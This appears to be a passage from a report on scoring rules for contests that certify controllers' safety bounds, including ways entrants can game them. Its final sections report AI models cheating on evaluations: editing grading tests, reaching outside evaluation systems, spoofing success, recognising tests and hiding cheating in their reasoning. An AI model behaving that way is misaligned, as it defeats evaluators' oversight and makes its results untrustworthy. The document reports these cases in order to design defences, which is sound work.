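Abate and colleagues explain the zero result for the vehicle and report the gap between IntervalMDP.jl's lower and upper bounds for most problems. They do not discuss why SySCoRe certified a probability of 0.973 for a building where IntervalMDP.jl certified one near zero, or why two of ProbReach's upper bounds are lower than hpnmg's results.

Khandait and colleagues left Part-X's limits largely unanalysed. They named no winner, because the tools work so differently and not every team attempted every problem. They want more teams to submit probabilistic guarantees in future. The organisers could check those guarantees against random search, which they already run on most of the benchmarks.

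## Scoring rules that favour tight and correct bounds

Some published bounds are too high and others are too low, so a contest needs a scoring rule that penalizes both errors, but penalizes bounds that are too low much more. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a claim and a test result into a number. Lower scores are better here.

### Why simple schemes fail

Under pass-or-fail testing, a claimed bound of b = 1 gets full marks because no violation count can refute it. An entrant who proves b = 0.002 can at best tie with that claim, and may fail through bad luck.

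The organiser could instead rank the surviving bounds from lowest to highest, but this encourages claims that are too low. For example, a controller with a true violation probability of p = 0.001 might be tested over 1,000 episodes at α = 0.05. Refuting a claimed bound of b = 0.00035 takes at least two violations, and this controller has at most one in 74% of tests. The claim is almost three times too low, but it usually survives and then ranks above any correct bound for the same controller.

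Statisticians use a stricter standard for forecasts. According to scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, a rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The best-known proper rule for probabilities is the logarithmic score. An entrant who reports b pays −ln b for each violation and −ln(1 − b) for each safe episode. The average cost is lowest at b = p, and any other report adds

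p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

per episode. With p = 0.001, the false bound b = 0.0005 adds about 0.00019 and the correct bound b = 0.002 adds about 0.00031. Over 10,000 episodes that is 1.9 points against 3.1, so the false bound wins. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, adds (b − p)² and favours the false bound by a factor of four.

Both rules work for estimates, where errors in either direction are equally bad. An upper bound needs a rule that penalises a bound that is too low more heavily than one that is too high.

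### The one-sided interval score

Such a rule exists for interval forecasts. It comes from Gneiting and Raftery (2007), whose general theory of proper scoring rules completed work that began in the 1950s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). A forecaster states a lower limit l and an upper limit u for an unknown quantity x, and expects x to fall outside each limit with probability δ. The score is the width of the interval plus a charge for any miss:

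(u − l) + (1/δ) × max(0, l − x) + (1/δ) × max(0, x − u).

Gneiting and Raftery write it with the opposite sign, so that higher scores are better.

A claimed bound is an interval from 0 to b, and the unknown quantity is p. Since p cannot be below 0, the middle term disappears and leaves the one-sided interval score:

S = b + (1/δ) × max(0, p − b).

The penalty starts at the claimed bound b, so a looser claim is penalised more. If the violation rate p is higher than b, the rule adds the shortfall p − b, multiplied by 20 when δ = 0.05.

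The best report under this rule is the value that the entrant thinks p exceeds with probability δ. To prove it, suppose the entrant raises b by a tiny amount h. The first term rises by h for certain. If p is above b, the shortfall shrinks by h and the second term falls by h/δ. The expected change in the score is therefore

h − (h/δ) × P(p > b) = h × (1 − P(p > b)/δ).

This is negative as long as P(p > b) > δ, so raising b improves the expected score. As b rises, P(p > b) can only fall. Once it drops below δ, raising b further worsens the expected score, so the minimum is where P(p > b) = δ.

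For example, an entrant is 98% sure that p is 0.01 but sees a 2% chance that an error in the world model makes it 0.1. The entrant's expected score for claiming 0.01 is

0.01 + (1/δ) × 0.02 × (0.1 − 0.01).

At δ = 0.05 this is 0.046, better than the 0.1 from claiming b = 0.1, so the entrant can ignore the possible error. At δ = 0.01 it is 0.19, so the entrant should claim b = 0.1. The organiser's choice of δ therefore determines how much doubt an entrant can leave out of a bound.

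### Scoring in powers of ten

The linear scale suits large probabilities, but safety bounds differ by powers of ten. With p = 0.001, the correct bounds 0.01 and 0.002 score 0.01 and 0.002, a difference of only 0.008. An entrant gains more than that by lowering a bound on a hard task from 0.30 to 0.29. The penalty for false bounds is also too weak. The false bound 0.0005 scores 0.0005 + 20 × 0.0005 = 0.0105, almost the same as the correct bound 0.01.

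Taking logarithms solves both problems:

S = log₁₀ b + (1/δ) × max(0, log₁₀ p − log₁₀ b).

The proof still works because logarithms preserve order: log₁₀ p exceeds log₁₀ b exactly when p exceeds b. The best report is therefore the same as before. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the two versions give these scores:

| Claimed bound b | Linear score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −2 |
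| 0.002 | 0.002 | −2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0105 | +2.7 |

Each tenfold reduction in a correct bound earns one point. A bound twice as high as the perfect claim of 0.001 scores 0.3 points less than that claim, and a bound half as high scores 5.7 points less. The vacuous bound b = 1 scores 0, less than any other correct bound but more than a bound that is too low by a factor of two.

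### Scoring against a count

Nobody knows p, so the judges have to use the test results. If they put the observed rate k/n in place of p, the best report becomes the value that k/n exceeds with probability δ. Even an entrant who knew that p was exactly 0.001 should claim 0.003 in a test of 1,000 episodes, because k/n is above 0.002 in 8% of tests and above 0.003 in only 2%. With 100,000 episodes, the best claim falls to about 0.00117, so small tests encourage looser bounds than large ones.

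For very safe controllers, a small test has the opposite effect. If p = 0.00004, a thousand episodes pass without a violation 96% of the time. Under the linear rule with δ = 0.05, the entrant's best claim is then b = 0, which is false.

In the log version, k = 0 is an even worse problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so there is never a shortfall, however low the claim. The score is then log₁₀ b, and an entrant who claims 10⁻⁵⁰ gets −50. For the controller with p = 0.00004, lowering the claim by another factor of ten earns one point for certain and adds 20 points of penalty with a probability of 3.9%, or 0.78 points on average, so claiming less always improves the expected score.

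The judges can repair this with a lower confidence limit and a floor. The limit, L, is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit at error rate α. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses the same limit in a different setting: its procedure accepts a change to an automated grader only if the lower limit on the share of errors repaired is high enough. The floor, f, is the smallest bound the contest can test. The judges raise both b and L to f if they are below it, and compute

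S = log₁₀ b + (1/δ) × max(0, log₁₀ L − log₁₀ b).

An entrant is now penalised only if the test refutes the bound, so a correct bound is penalised with probability at most α. A claim below the floor earns no extra credit, and the rule can still score a run with no violations.

However, L is usually below p, so the rule can reward claims that are slightly too low. The best claim is now the value that L exceeds with probability δ. L exceeds p with probability at most α, and close to α in large tests, so the organiser should set α equal to δ to keep the best claim close to p. For an entrant who knows that p = 0.001, the best claim is then 0.00092 with 10,000 episodes and 0.000998 with 100,000. If the organiser used α = 0.001 with δ = 0.05, the best claim with 10,000 episodes would fall to 0.00058. The judges can keep α = δ for the score and still use the stricter α when deciding whether to state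 publicly that a certificate is wrong.

### What wrong claims cost elsewhere

SV-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify software, has used the same scoring scheme since 2021. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, by Beyer and Strejček (2026), lists two points for a correct proof that a program meets its specification, −32 for a wrong proof, one for a correctly reported bug and −16 for a false alarm. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that VNN-COMP, which tests verifiers of neural networks, gives ten points for a correct result and −150 for an incorrect one. Both competitions give zero points for an answer of "unknown".

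These points imply a value of δ. If a tool's proof is wrong with probability q, submitting it to SV-COMP earns 2(1 − q) − 32q points on average, which is positive only if q is below 1/17, or 5.9%. The points for bugs give the same limit, and VNN-COMP's points give a limit of 1/16, or 6.25%. A contest with δ = 0.05 would be slightly stricter than either.

Both competitions apply a fixed penalty for every wrong answer, which suits questions with a definite yes or no. SV-COMP's tasks come with expected results, and in many categories a correct answer earns points only if an independent program confirms the evidence submitted with it. Disputed verdicts are harder to handle with a fixed penalty. In 2025, VNN-COMP's organisers found inputs that, because of rounding, broke a specification on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once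 with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the tool NNV went from no incorrect results to 19 and fell from fifth place to sixth. Under the one-sided interval score, a bound that the test only just refutes would receive a very small penalty.

VNN-COMP also shows how normalising scores can weaken a penalty. Kaulen and colleagues scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. Under the tolerance, SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, but its total fell only from 593.3 to 529.0. Each error loses 150 points, so something must limit the loss on each benchmark. The organisers probably count negative benchmark totals as zero. In that case, a tool that has already made several errors on a benchmark would lose nothing by making more. The log score needs no such scaling because one point means a factor of ten on every task, so the organiser can average an entrant's scores.

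Bank regulators have to reward tightness as well as correctness. Under the Basel rules, a bank states its value-at-risk every day, a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. This is like a claimed bound with b fixed at 0.01, except that the bank chooses the size of the loss and not the probability. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts banks into zones by the number of exceptions, meaning days with a larger loss than stated:

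| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00 |

A correct model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that there are three zones because no single limit on exceptions would both reject few correct models and accept few incorrect ones. If regulators rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of correct models and accept 12.8% of those with a true exception rate of 3%. If they rejected only models with seven or more, the figures would be 1.4% and 37.5%.

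For other sample sizes, amber begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. Red begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. For b = 0.001 and 10,000 episodes, amber would begin at 15 violations and red at 24. A contest organiser could hold some episodes in reserve and use them for the amber cases.

Capital requirements reward banks for stating tight bounds on their losses. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) describes a rule that sets required capital at a multiplier times the value-at-risk, so a bank that states a lower loss needs less capital. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* describes the penalties for exceptions as a way to offset this incentive to understate.

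The present multipliers are a weak deterrent by themselves. The Committee designed them to bring a bank's capital back up to the 99% standard. If losses follow a normal distribution, a bank with ten exceptions in 250 days has stated about three-quarters of its true 99% loss, and raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.0 makes up the difference almost exactly. The multiplier does not rise further after ten exceptions. A bank that stated half its true 99% loss would have about 31 exceptions a year, but if its capital were simply the multiplier times the stated loss, it would hold 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 times the true loss instead of 1.5 times. In powers of ten, the low claim lowers capital by 0.30 and the higher multiplier raises it by only 0.12. The one-sided interval score with δ = 0.05 would give a penalty of 6.0 for the same error.

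More seriously, the supervisor can forbid a bank to use its own model. A single trading desk automatically loses permission to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year.

Even with a reward for tightness, banks have made very loose claims. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks over 7,354 trading days. They found two exceptions, whereas accurate claims would have produced 74. They attributed this to extreme caution and to banks underestimating how much gains in one business offset losses in another.

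### Counting useful work

The score also has to measure how well the controller does its job. Otherwise, the designers of a delivery robot that never leaves its bay could win by truthfully claiming the lowest allowed bound, since the robot would never hit anyone.

A driving contest in the CARLA simulator shows how this can go wrong. Its driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction. A collision with a pedestrian halved the factor, and a collision with another vehicle multiplied it by 0.6. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that cars could gain by stopping early. If infractions multiply the factor by I for every kilometre driven, a car that completes a fraction x of a route of L kilometres scores about

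100 × x × I^(xL).

The first part grows in proportion to distance, but the penalty compounds. For their own system, with I = 0.43 and L = 10.3, the score is highest at x = 0.115, or about 1.2 kilometres. On a route of length L, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907.

Their experiments confirmed it. The system completed 69% of each route on average and scored 0.96 when it tried to drive the whole way, but completed 11% and scored 5.10 when it stopped soon after the first kilometre. On the official leaderboard, none of the good entries completed more than about 18% of the route, so Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that all of them were stopping early, whether or not their designers intended it.

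They proposed multiplying route completion by I, the penalty per kilometre, so that driving further always helps. *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives another formula, in which the penalty factor is

1/(1 + total infraction points),

with 1.0 point for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. If a full route brings r points on average, a car that completes a fraction x scores roughly 100x/(1 + rx). This rises with x for every r, so early stopping doesn't pay. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) warns that earlier published results for two leading systems relied on the flawed formula.

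L2RPN, a contest for controllers of power grids, deals with idleness by giving a controller that does nothing a score of 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). A blackout costs so much that a controller that avoids one always beats one that does not. In the version that *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes, cutting costs by 80% compared with doing nothing earns 100 points, and a 40% cut earns 50. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends comparing a trained controller with the idle one as a simple check that it has learned anything.

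A contest for safety bounds can measure performance, t, on a similar scale, with 0 for an idle controller and 1 for a good reference controller. Episodes that end in a violation should count as no work done. Adding t to the safety score would not be enough. An idle controller with a bound of 0.0001 has a safety score of −4, while a fully working one with a bound of 0.01 has −2, so the idle one would win unless performance was worth more than two points. Multiplication works better:

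final score = t × S.

An idle controller then scores 0, the same as an entrant who claims the vacuous bound b = 1. Multiplying by t scales the reward and the penalty equally, so it does not change the best claim for a given controller. Entrants also cannot expect to gain by doing less work with the same bound. They can always get S = 0 by claiming b = 1, so their expected S with the best claim is never above zero, and a larger t cannot make it worse.

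Stopping early doesn't improve the score either, as long as violations are spread evenly over the task. Stopping after a fraction x of the work multiplies both t and the violation probability by x. For any full-task bound below about 0.37, the lower performance reduces the score more than the tighter bound raises it.

The formula fixes a trade-off between safety and performance, and the organiser should check that it is acceptable. Lowering a correct bound from 0.01 to 0.001 changes S from −2 to −3, which offsets a loss of up to a third of the controller's performance.

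### A worked contest

Four teams enter robots that carry parcels across a warehouse. A violation occurs if a robot touches a person or a shelf. The organiser runs 20,000 episodes per entrant, with α = δ = 0.05 and a floor of 0.0001. At that floor, the test has a 93% chance of detecting a bound that is five times too low. Performance is the number of parcels delivered per hour, relative to the reference robot. Each entrant is named after its strategy.

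| Entrant | Claimed bound b | Violations k | Observed rate k/n | Lower limit L | Performance t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00027 | 0.9 |
| Tight | 0.002 | 30 | 0.0015 | 0.00108 | 0.8 |
| Bold | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.0010 | 0.00066 | 1.0 |
| Timid | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

For Loose, Tight and Timid, L is no higher than b once the judges have applied the floor, so there is no penalty. Bold's lower limit is 1.33 times its claim. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.122, which costs 0.122 × 20 = 2.45 points, and so

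S = −3.30 + 2.45 = −0.85.

Multiplying by performance gives the ranking:

| Place | Entrant | Safety score S | Performance t | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tight | −2.70 | 0.8 | −2.16 |
| 2 | Loose | −2.00 | 0.9 | −1.80 |
| 3 | Bold | −0.85 | 1.0 | −0.85 |
| 4 | Timid | −4.00 | 0.1 | −0.40 |

Tight wins even though Loose's robot had a third as many violations, because the contest ranks teams on what they guarantee. A warehouse owner relying on Loose's certificate would have to plan for one violation in 100 episodes. Loose could have won with the same robot by proving a bound of 0.0039 or less. Tight's lead also depends on its speed, and it would have finished behind Loose if its performance had been below about 0.67.

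Bold had the fastest robot but lost its advantage by claiming too low a violation probability. If the true probability is 0.001, the test refutes Bold's claim of 0.0005 in 84% of contests. In the other 16%, the test fails to refute the false claim, and Bold takes first place with a score of −3.30. Bold's score averages about −0.85 over many contests, whereas an honest claim of 0.001 would average −2.97, enough to win.

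The ranking changes with δ and n. In the next table, α always equals δ, the observed violation rates stay the same, and the floor is inversely proportional to n.

| Episodes n | δ | Loose | Tight | Bold | Timid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05 | −1.80 | −2.16 | −3.00 | −0.30 | Bold |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | −1.80 | −2.16 | −2.26 | −0.40 | Bold |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | −1.80 | −2.16 | −0.85 | −0.40 | Tight |
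| 20,000 | 0.01 | −1.80 | −2.16 | +1.17 | −0.40 | Tight |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | −1.80 | −2.16 | −3.30 | −0.40 | Bold |
| 200,000 | 0.05 | −1.80 | −2.16 | +1.67 | −0.40 | Tight |

With 2,000 episodes, Bold has only two violations, too few to refute its claim. The floor is 0.001, so the judges score the claim as 0.001, which is also Bold's observed rate. With 200,000 episodes, the evidence against the claim is overwhelming, and Bold comes last.

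As δ shrinks, Bold drops from first to last and then returns to first. At δ = 0.2 the penalty is so mild that Bold wins despite the refutation. At 0.01 Bold comes last, but at 0.001 it comes first again. A smaller δ makes each penalty heavier, but because α shrinks with it, the judges also need stronger evidence before they impose one. At 0.001 they need 22 violations to refute Bold's claim, and they have 20. In the test with 200,000 episodes, the same δ would give Bold a score of almost +200.

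An organiser who wants a strict δ therefore has to run more episodes. At δ = 0.05, it takes about 25,000 episodes to have a 90% chance of detecting that the true violation rate is twice a claimed bound of 0.0005. If the organiser can't run that many, raising the floor is safer than lowering δ, because it removes the credit for claims that the test cannot check.

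## Ways to score well without a sound bound

The warehouse contest scored each entrant on its claimed bound, its violations and its robot's speed, regardless of what the bound was based on. Entrants can exploit this, as well as the prize, the test set, the choice of tasks or the scoring software. Most of these tricks leave evidence, and an organiser can reduce the gain from each with a suitable rule.

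### Running the simulator and proving nothing

Anyone who has the test simulator can estimate the violation probability p by running it. Suppose p = 0.001 and an entrant runs a million episodes, which takes about three hours on 100 processors at one second per episode. About 1,000 violations will occur, and the 95% upper limit on p will be about 0.00105. If the entrant claims that figure as a bound, the log score is −2.98. A rival with an equally safe controller and a proof of b = 0.01 scores −2, so the entrant without a proof wins by almost a full point.

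Such claims lie a few per cent above the observed rate on every task, regardless of the number of variables or the length of episodes, whereas certified bounds usually loosen as either grows. A tight claim may still come from a good proof, since Xue's certificates came within 10% of the simulated failure rate.

If the entrant used fresh episodes, the simulated figure is a sound statistical limit on the average violation rate in that simulator, but it doesn't cover every starting state or any other environment.

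The most direct remedy is to require a machine-checked certificate. The organiser writes the world model and the claim in a formal language such as Lean, leaving b blank, and the entrant supplies b and a proof that a checking program accepts. Entrants should not write the model, because they could leave out the noise and prove almost any bound. For a barrier certificate, the entrant writes the polynomial for each condition as a sum of squares with exact fractions. The program then multiplies out the squares and compares coefficients. This check would have rejected the integrator-chain certificate if its equations were printed accurately.

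AI has made this rule much easier to impose. In November 2026, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* noted, but did not yet discuss, the announcement of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Proving three conditions on a polynomial is routine by comparison, and an organiser can reasonably expect entrants to have an AI system write the proof.

Formalising a proof does not tighten its bound, so if no polynomial of degree 4 can certify less than 0.2, the formal version will give 0.2 as well. Someone also has to confirm that the formal model matches the simulator. A thermostat's equations take a few lines, but a driving simulator has a lot of code for collisions, sensors and traffic. The rule is therefore practical for tasks with short published equations but still takes a lot of work for complex simulators.

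The earlier remedy, keeping test values secret within a published range, does little if b is an average over that range, because entrants can still estimate the average by simulating randomly drawn values. If b has to hold for every value, simulation takes far more work. Twenty quantities, each at its lowest or highest value, have about a million combinations. Confirming b = 0.001 for each combination, with 2,995 violation-free episodes, would take about 100 years on one processor. An entrant who made a good guess at the worst combination could avoid most of that work, so secret values make an unproved claim riskier but don't rule it out.

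Finally, the organiser could accept that the contest measures forecasting. Good forecasts of failure rates are useful, especially for systems that nobody can yet verify, but a contest that rewards only forecasts gives entrants no reason to improve certificates. It is probably best to run two rankings with the same tasks and scoring rule, one for certified bounds and one open to any claim. If the best claims for the same controller are 0.01 with a proof and 0.00105 without one, requiring a proof has made the best claim about ten times looser.

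### Gambling on a low bound

Proper scoring rules work only if entrants want the best average score. If only the winner gets a prize, entrants want the best chance of coming first, and a gamble can improve that chance while worsening their average score.

Suppose entrant A knows that its controller has p = 0.01, and entrant B knows that its own has p = 0.015. Both controllers work equally well. The organiser runs 1,000 episodes for each with α = δ = 0.05, and A claims 0.01. B can claim the truth or a bound just below A's:

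| B's claim | B's average score | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | −1.8 | under 3% |
| 0.0095 | −1.2 | 57% |

If B makes the honest claim, B wins only if A is unlucky and has at least 17 violations. B's false claim scores −2.02 if the test does not refute it, which narrowly beats A's −2. Refuting it takes 16 violations, and B's controller has 15 or fewer in 57% of tests. A could respond by claiming 0.0094, which also takes 16 violations to refute, so both entrants have reason to claim a lower violation rate than they believe.

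Forecasting contests have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) showed that choosing the forecaster with the best total score encourages overconfident reports. An extended paper with the same title (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest to predict basketball results, run by the data-science platform Kaggle. The winner modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the prize-winning top five.

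The leader can have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a forecaster who knows far more than the others can gain by reporting less extreme probabilities, however many events there are. This lowers the forecaster's average score but also makes it vary less, which protects the lead. A safety entrant that is well ahead could likewise reduce its risk of refutation by claiming a looser bound than it has proved. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will report roughly what they believe if both have a chance of winning and each is unsure enough about the other's reports.

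The remedy that Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2018 is a lottery. For every event, the organiser awards one point at random, and the entrant with the most points wins the prize. With N entrants, the probability that entrant i gets the point is

1/N + (1/N) × (R_i − average R of the other entrants),

where R is a proper score on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. If two entrants score 0.9 and 0.7, their chances are 0.6 and 0.4. An entrant's report affects its own chance only through its own score, so the report that gives the best expected score also gives the best chance of the point. Some randomness is unavoidable, because the 2021 paper proves that no deterministic contest can always make the truthful report strictly best.

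The events have to be independent. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, many events all occur together with probability 0.8. If one of two forecasters reports 1 instead of 0.8, it gains a small advantage in every lottery when the events occur, so it wins the prize nearly 80% of the time. Episodes of one task are similarly linked because they share an unknown p, so a safety contest should hold one lottery per task, not one per episode.

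This leaves too few lotteries to identify the best entrant reliably. With N entrants, even a perfect forecaster wins each lottery with probability at most 2/N. For 20 entrants and a gap of 0.1 in average quadratic score, the original analysis required about 530,000 events for a 95% chance of choosing the best. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to about 70,000. It also proposes a smoother selection rule, under which entrants report approximately what they believe and the number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of N.

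The log score works particularly badly with the lottery because its range is so wide. With a floor of 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, it can range from −4 to 76. Rescaling the scores to fit between 0 and 1 shrinks a one-point lead so much that, with two entrants, one who leads by a point on every task has only a 50.6% chance of winning each lottery. That entrant would need about 17,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of the prize.

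A more practical rule is to pay every entrant a fixed sum for each point below zero in its total over all tasks. The organiser should not divide a fixed pot in proportion to scores, because the value of a point would then depend on the results. Witkowski and colleagues show that when a pot is divided this way, a forecaster who believes 0.9 can gain by reporting 0.8. If sponsors insist on a single winner, the organiser can at least run enough episodes to make gambles unlikely to succeed. In the two-entrant example, 20,000 episodes would refute B's false claim almost every time.

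### Submitting until the claim fits

If a public leaderboard reuses the same test episodes, entrants can fit their claims to them. Even if it shows only whether the test refuted a bound, an entrant can find the lowest surviving bound between 0.0001 and 1 to within 1% in ten submissions, by halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale each time. That bound is usually below p.

Entrants can also fit the controller to the test episodes. Suppose a team submits 100 variants, each with a true violation rate of p = 0.001, and their violations in the same 10,000 episodes are independent. The luckiest variant will have four violations or fewer 95% of the time. With four violations, the team could claim a bound of 0.00014, about a seventh of the true rate, and still pass the test. That claim would fail on a fresh batch of 10,000 episodes 97% of the time, so a large drop in performance on new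 episodes is the clearest sign of this problem.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates an extreme version on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score better than chance on the leaderboard but are useless on new questions. The false improvement grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

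Their remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the entrant learns almost nothing from small, lucky improvements. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is then at most proportional to

(log(number of submissions)/n)^(1/3).

They also give a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the top ten hardly changed.

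The Ladder's guarantee is too weak for small violation probabilities. With 100 submissions and 10,000 episodes, the expression is about 0.08, far above a bound of 0.001. The automatic margin relies on a normal approximation, which Blum and Hardt warn is poor when error rates are close to zero. The Ladder also assumes one account per entrant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

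In simulation, the solution is simpler because the organiser can draw fresh seeds for every submission. The organiser must still not let entrants keep their best result. In the warehouse contest, the false claim of 0.0005 passed 16% of tests, so with ten attempts it would pass at least once 83% of the time. The organiser should count only one evaluation, run on seeds drawn after the deadline for claims. Entrants can practise on other seeds before then, with limits only to save computing time. The Ladder and strict submission limits are more useful for hardware trials, where new episodes are expensive.

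### Entering only the easy tasks

An entrant can improve its average score by skipping tasks on which its bound would be loose. Suppose lower scores are better, and one team scores −3 on two tasks and skips the other eight. Another team also scores −3 on those two tasks and scores −1 on each of the other eight. If the organiser averages only the tasks entered, the first team leads by −3 to −1.4, although it has done strictly less.

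The organiser can score a missing claim as b = 1, which gives 0 points. The averages over all ten tasks are then −0.6 and −1.4, and the second team wins. Entrants have no expected loss from entering a hard task, because they can always choose a bound high enough to be safe. Publishing the number of tasks entered alongside the average also helps readers tell a specialised tool from a generally weak one.

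Entrants should commit to their tasks before they see any test results. Otherwise, they can withdraw claims that are about to fail. They could also enter under several names and publicise only the entry that did well, so the organiser should allow one entry per team and publish every result.

### Recognising the test

A controller may behave carefully only when it detects the test environment. If every simulated episode starts at midnight, for example, a delivery robot could slow down whenever the clock reads midnight. Its violation rate would stay within the claimed bound during the test but exceed it in the warehouse.

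To check for this, the organiser can run a second, disguised batch with the same physics but with irrelevant clues, such as dates, file names and background images, that look like those of real use. Suppose the controller has 10 violations in 10,000 ordinary episodes and 40 in 10,000 disguised ones. If the true rates were equal, at least 40 of the 50 violations would fall in the disguised batch only about once in 84,000 trials.

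This comparison can catch only clues that the organiser thinks to change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Removing inputs is a stronger defence. If the controller receives only the measurements in the certified world model, and the certificate covers every possible value of them, then it also covers any trigger hidden among those values. The certificate does not cover a controller that can also read an input outside that model, such as the clock.

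Language models used as controllers make this harder because they respond to so many details of their input. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, according to a passage thezvi quotes.

### AI agents as entrants

AI agents can now design controllers, run simulations and write proofs, so some entrants may be agents working with little supervision. They can use all the tricks above, and they may also attack the scoring system. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which AI models cheated in 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the model.

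Even the lowest rate is too high for a contest that relies on good behaviour. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of attempts and makes 200 independent attempts during a contest, it has an 80% chance of cheating at least once. The rate in a real contest could be higher or lower, since it depends on the opportunities the agent finds. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, as TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* explains.

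*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports similar behaviour. Every model the institute tested for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. When one cybersecurity task was accidentally impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor safeguard.

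Separating entrants from the scoring system works better. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found agents editing the tests that would grade their code. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. A contest can apply this principle by accepting only a controller, a bound and a certificate, and running them on machines the entrant cannot reach. The organiser should load clean copies of the simulator, monitor and proof checker for each evaluation, and cut off internet access. The controller should run in a separate process that receives measurements and returns actions, with no access to seeds or logs.

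Separation does not fix flaws in the scoring rules. In one CAISI test, a model was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server unresponsive. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring system counted this as success. A controller could similarly crash the simulator just before a collision, so the monitor never records one. The organiser should count as a violation any episode that the controller prevents from finishing.

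Some benchmarks now test for this behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks that they could shortcut by skipping checks or altering the evaluation functions. A contest could include a trap, such as a task on which random disturbances cause a violation in at least 30% of episodes whatever the controller does. An entrant with almost no violations on that task has found a fault in the simulator or interfered with the scoring, and the judges should inspect its other results before publishing a ranking.
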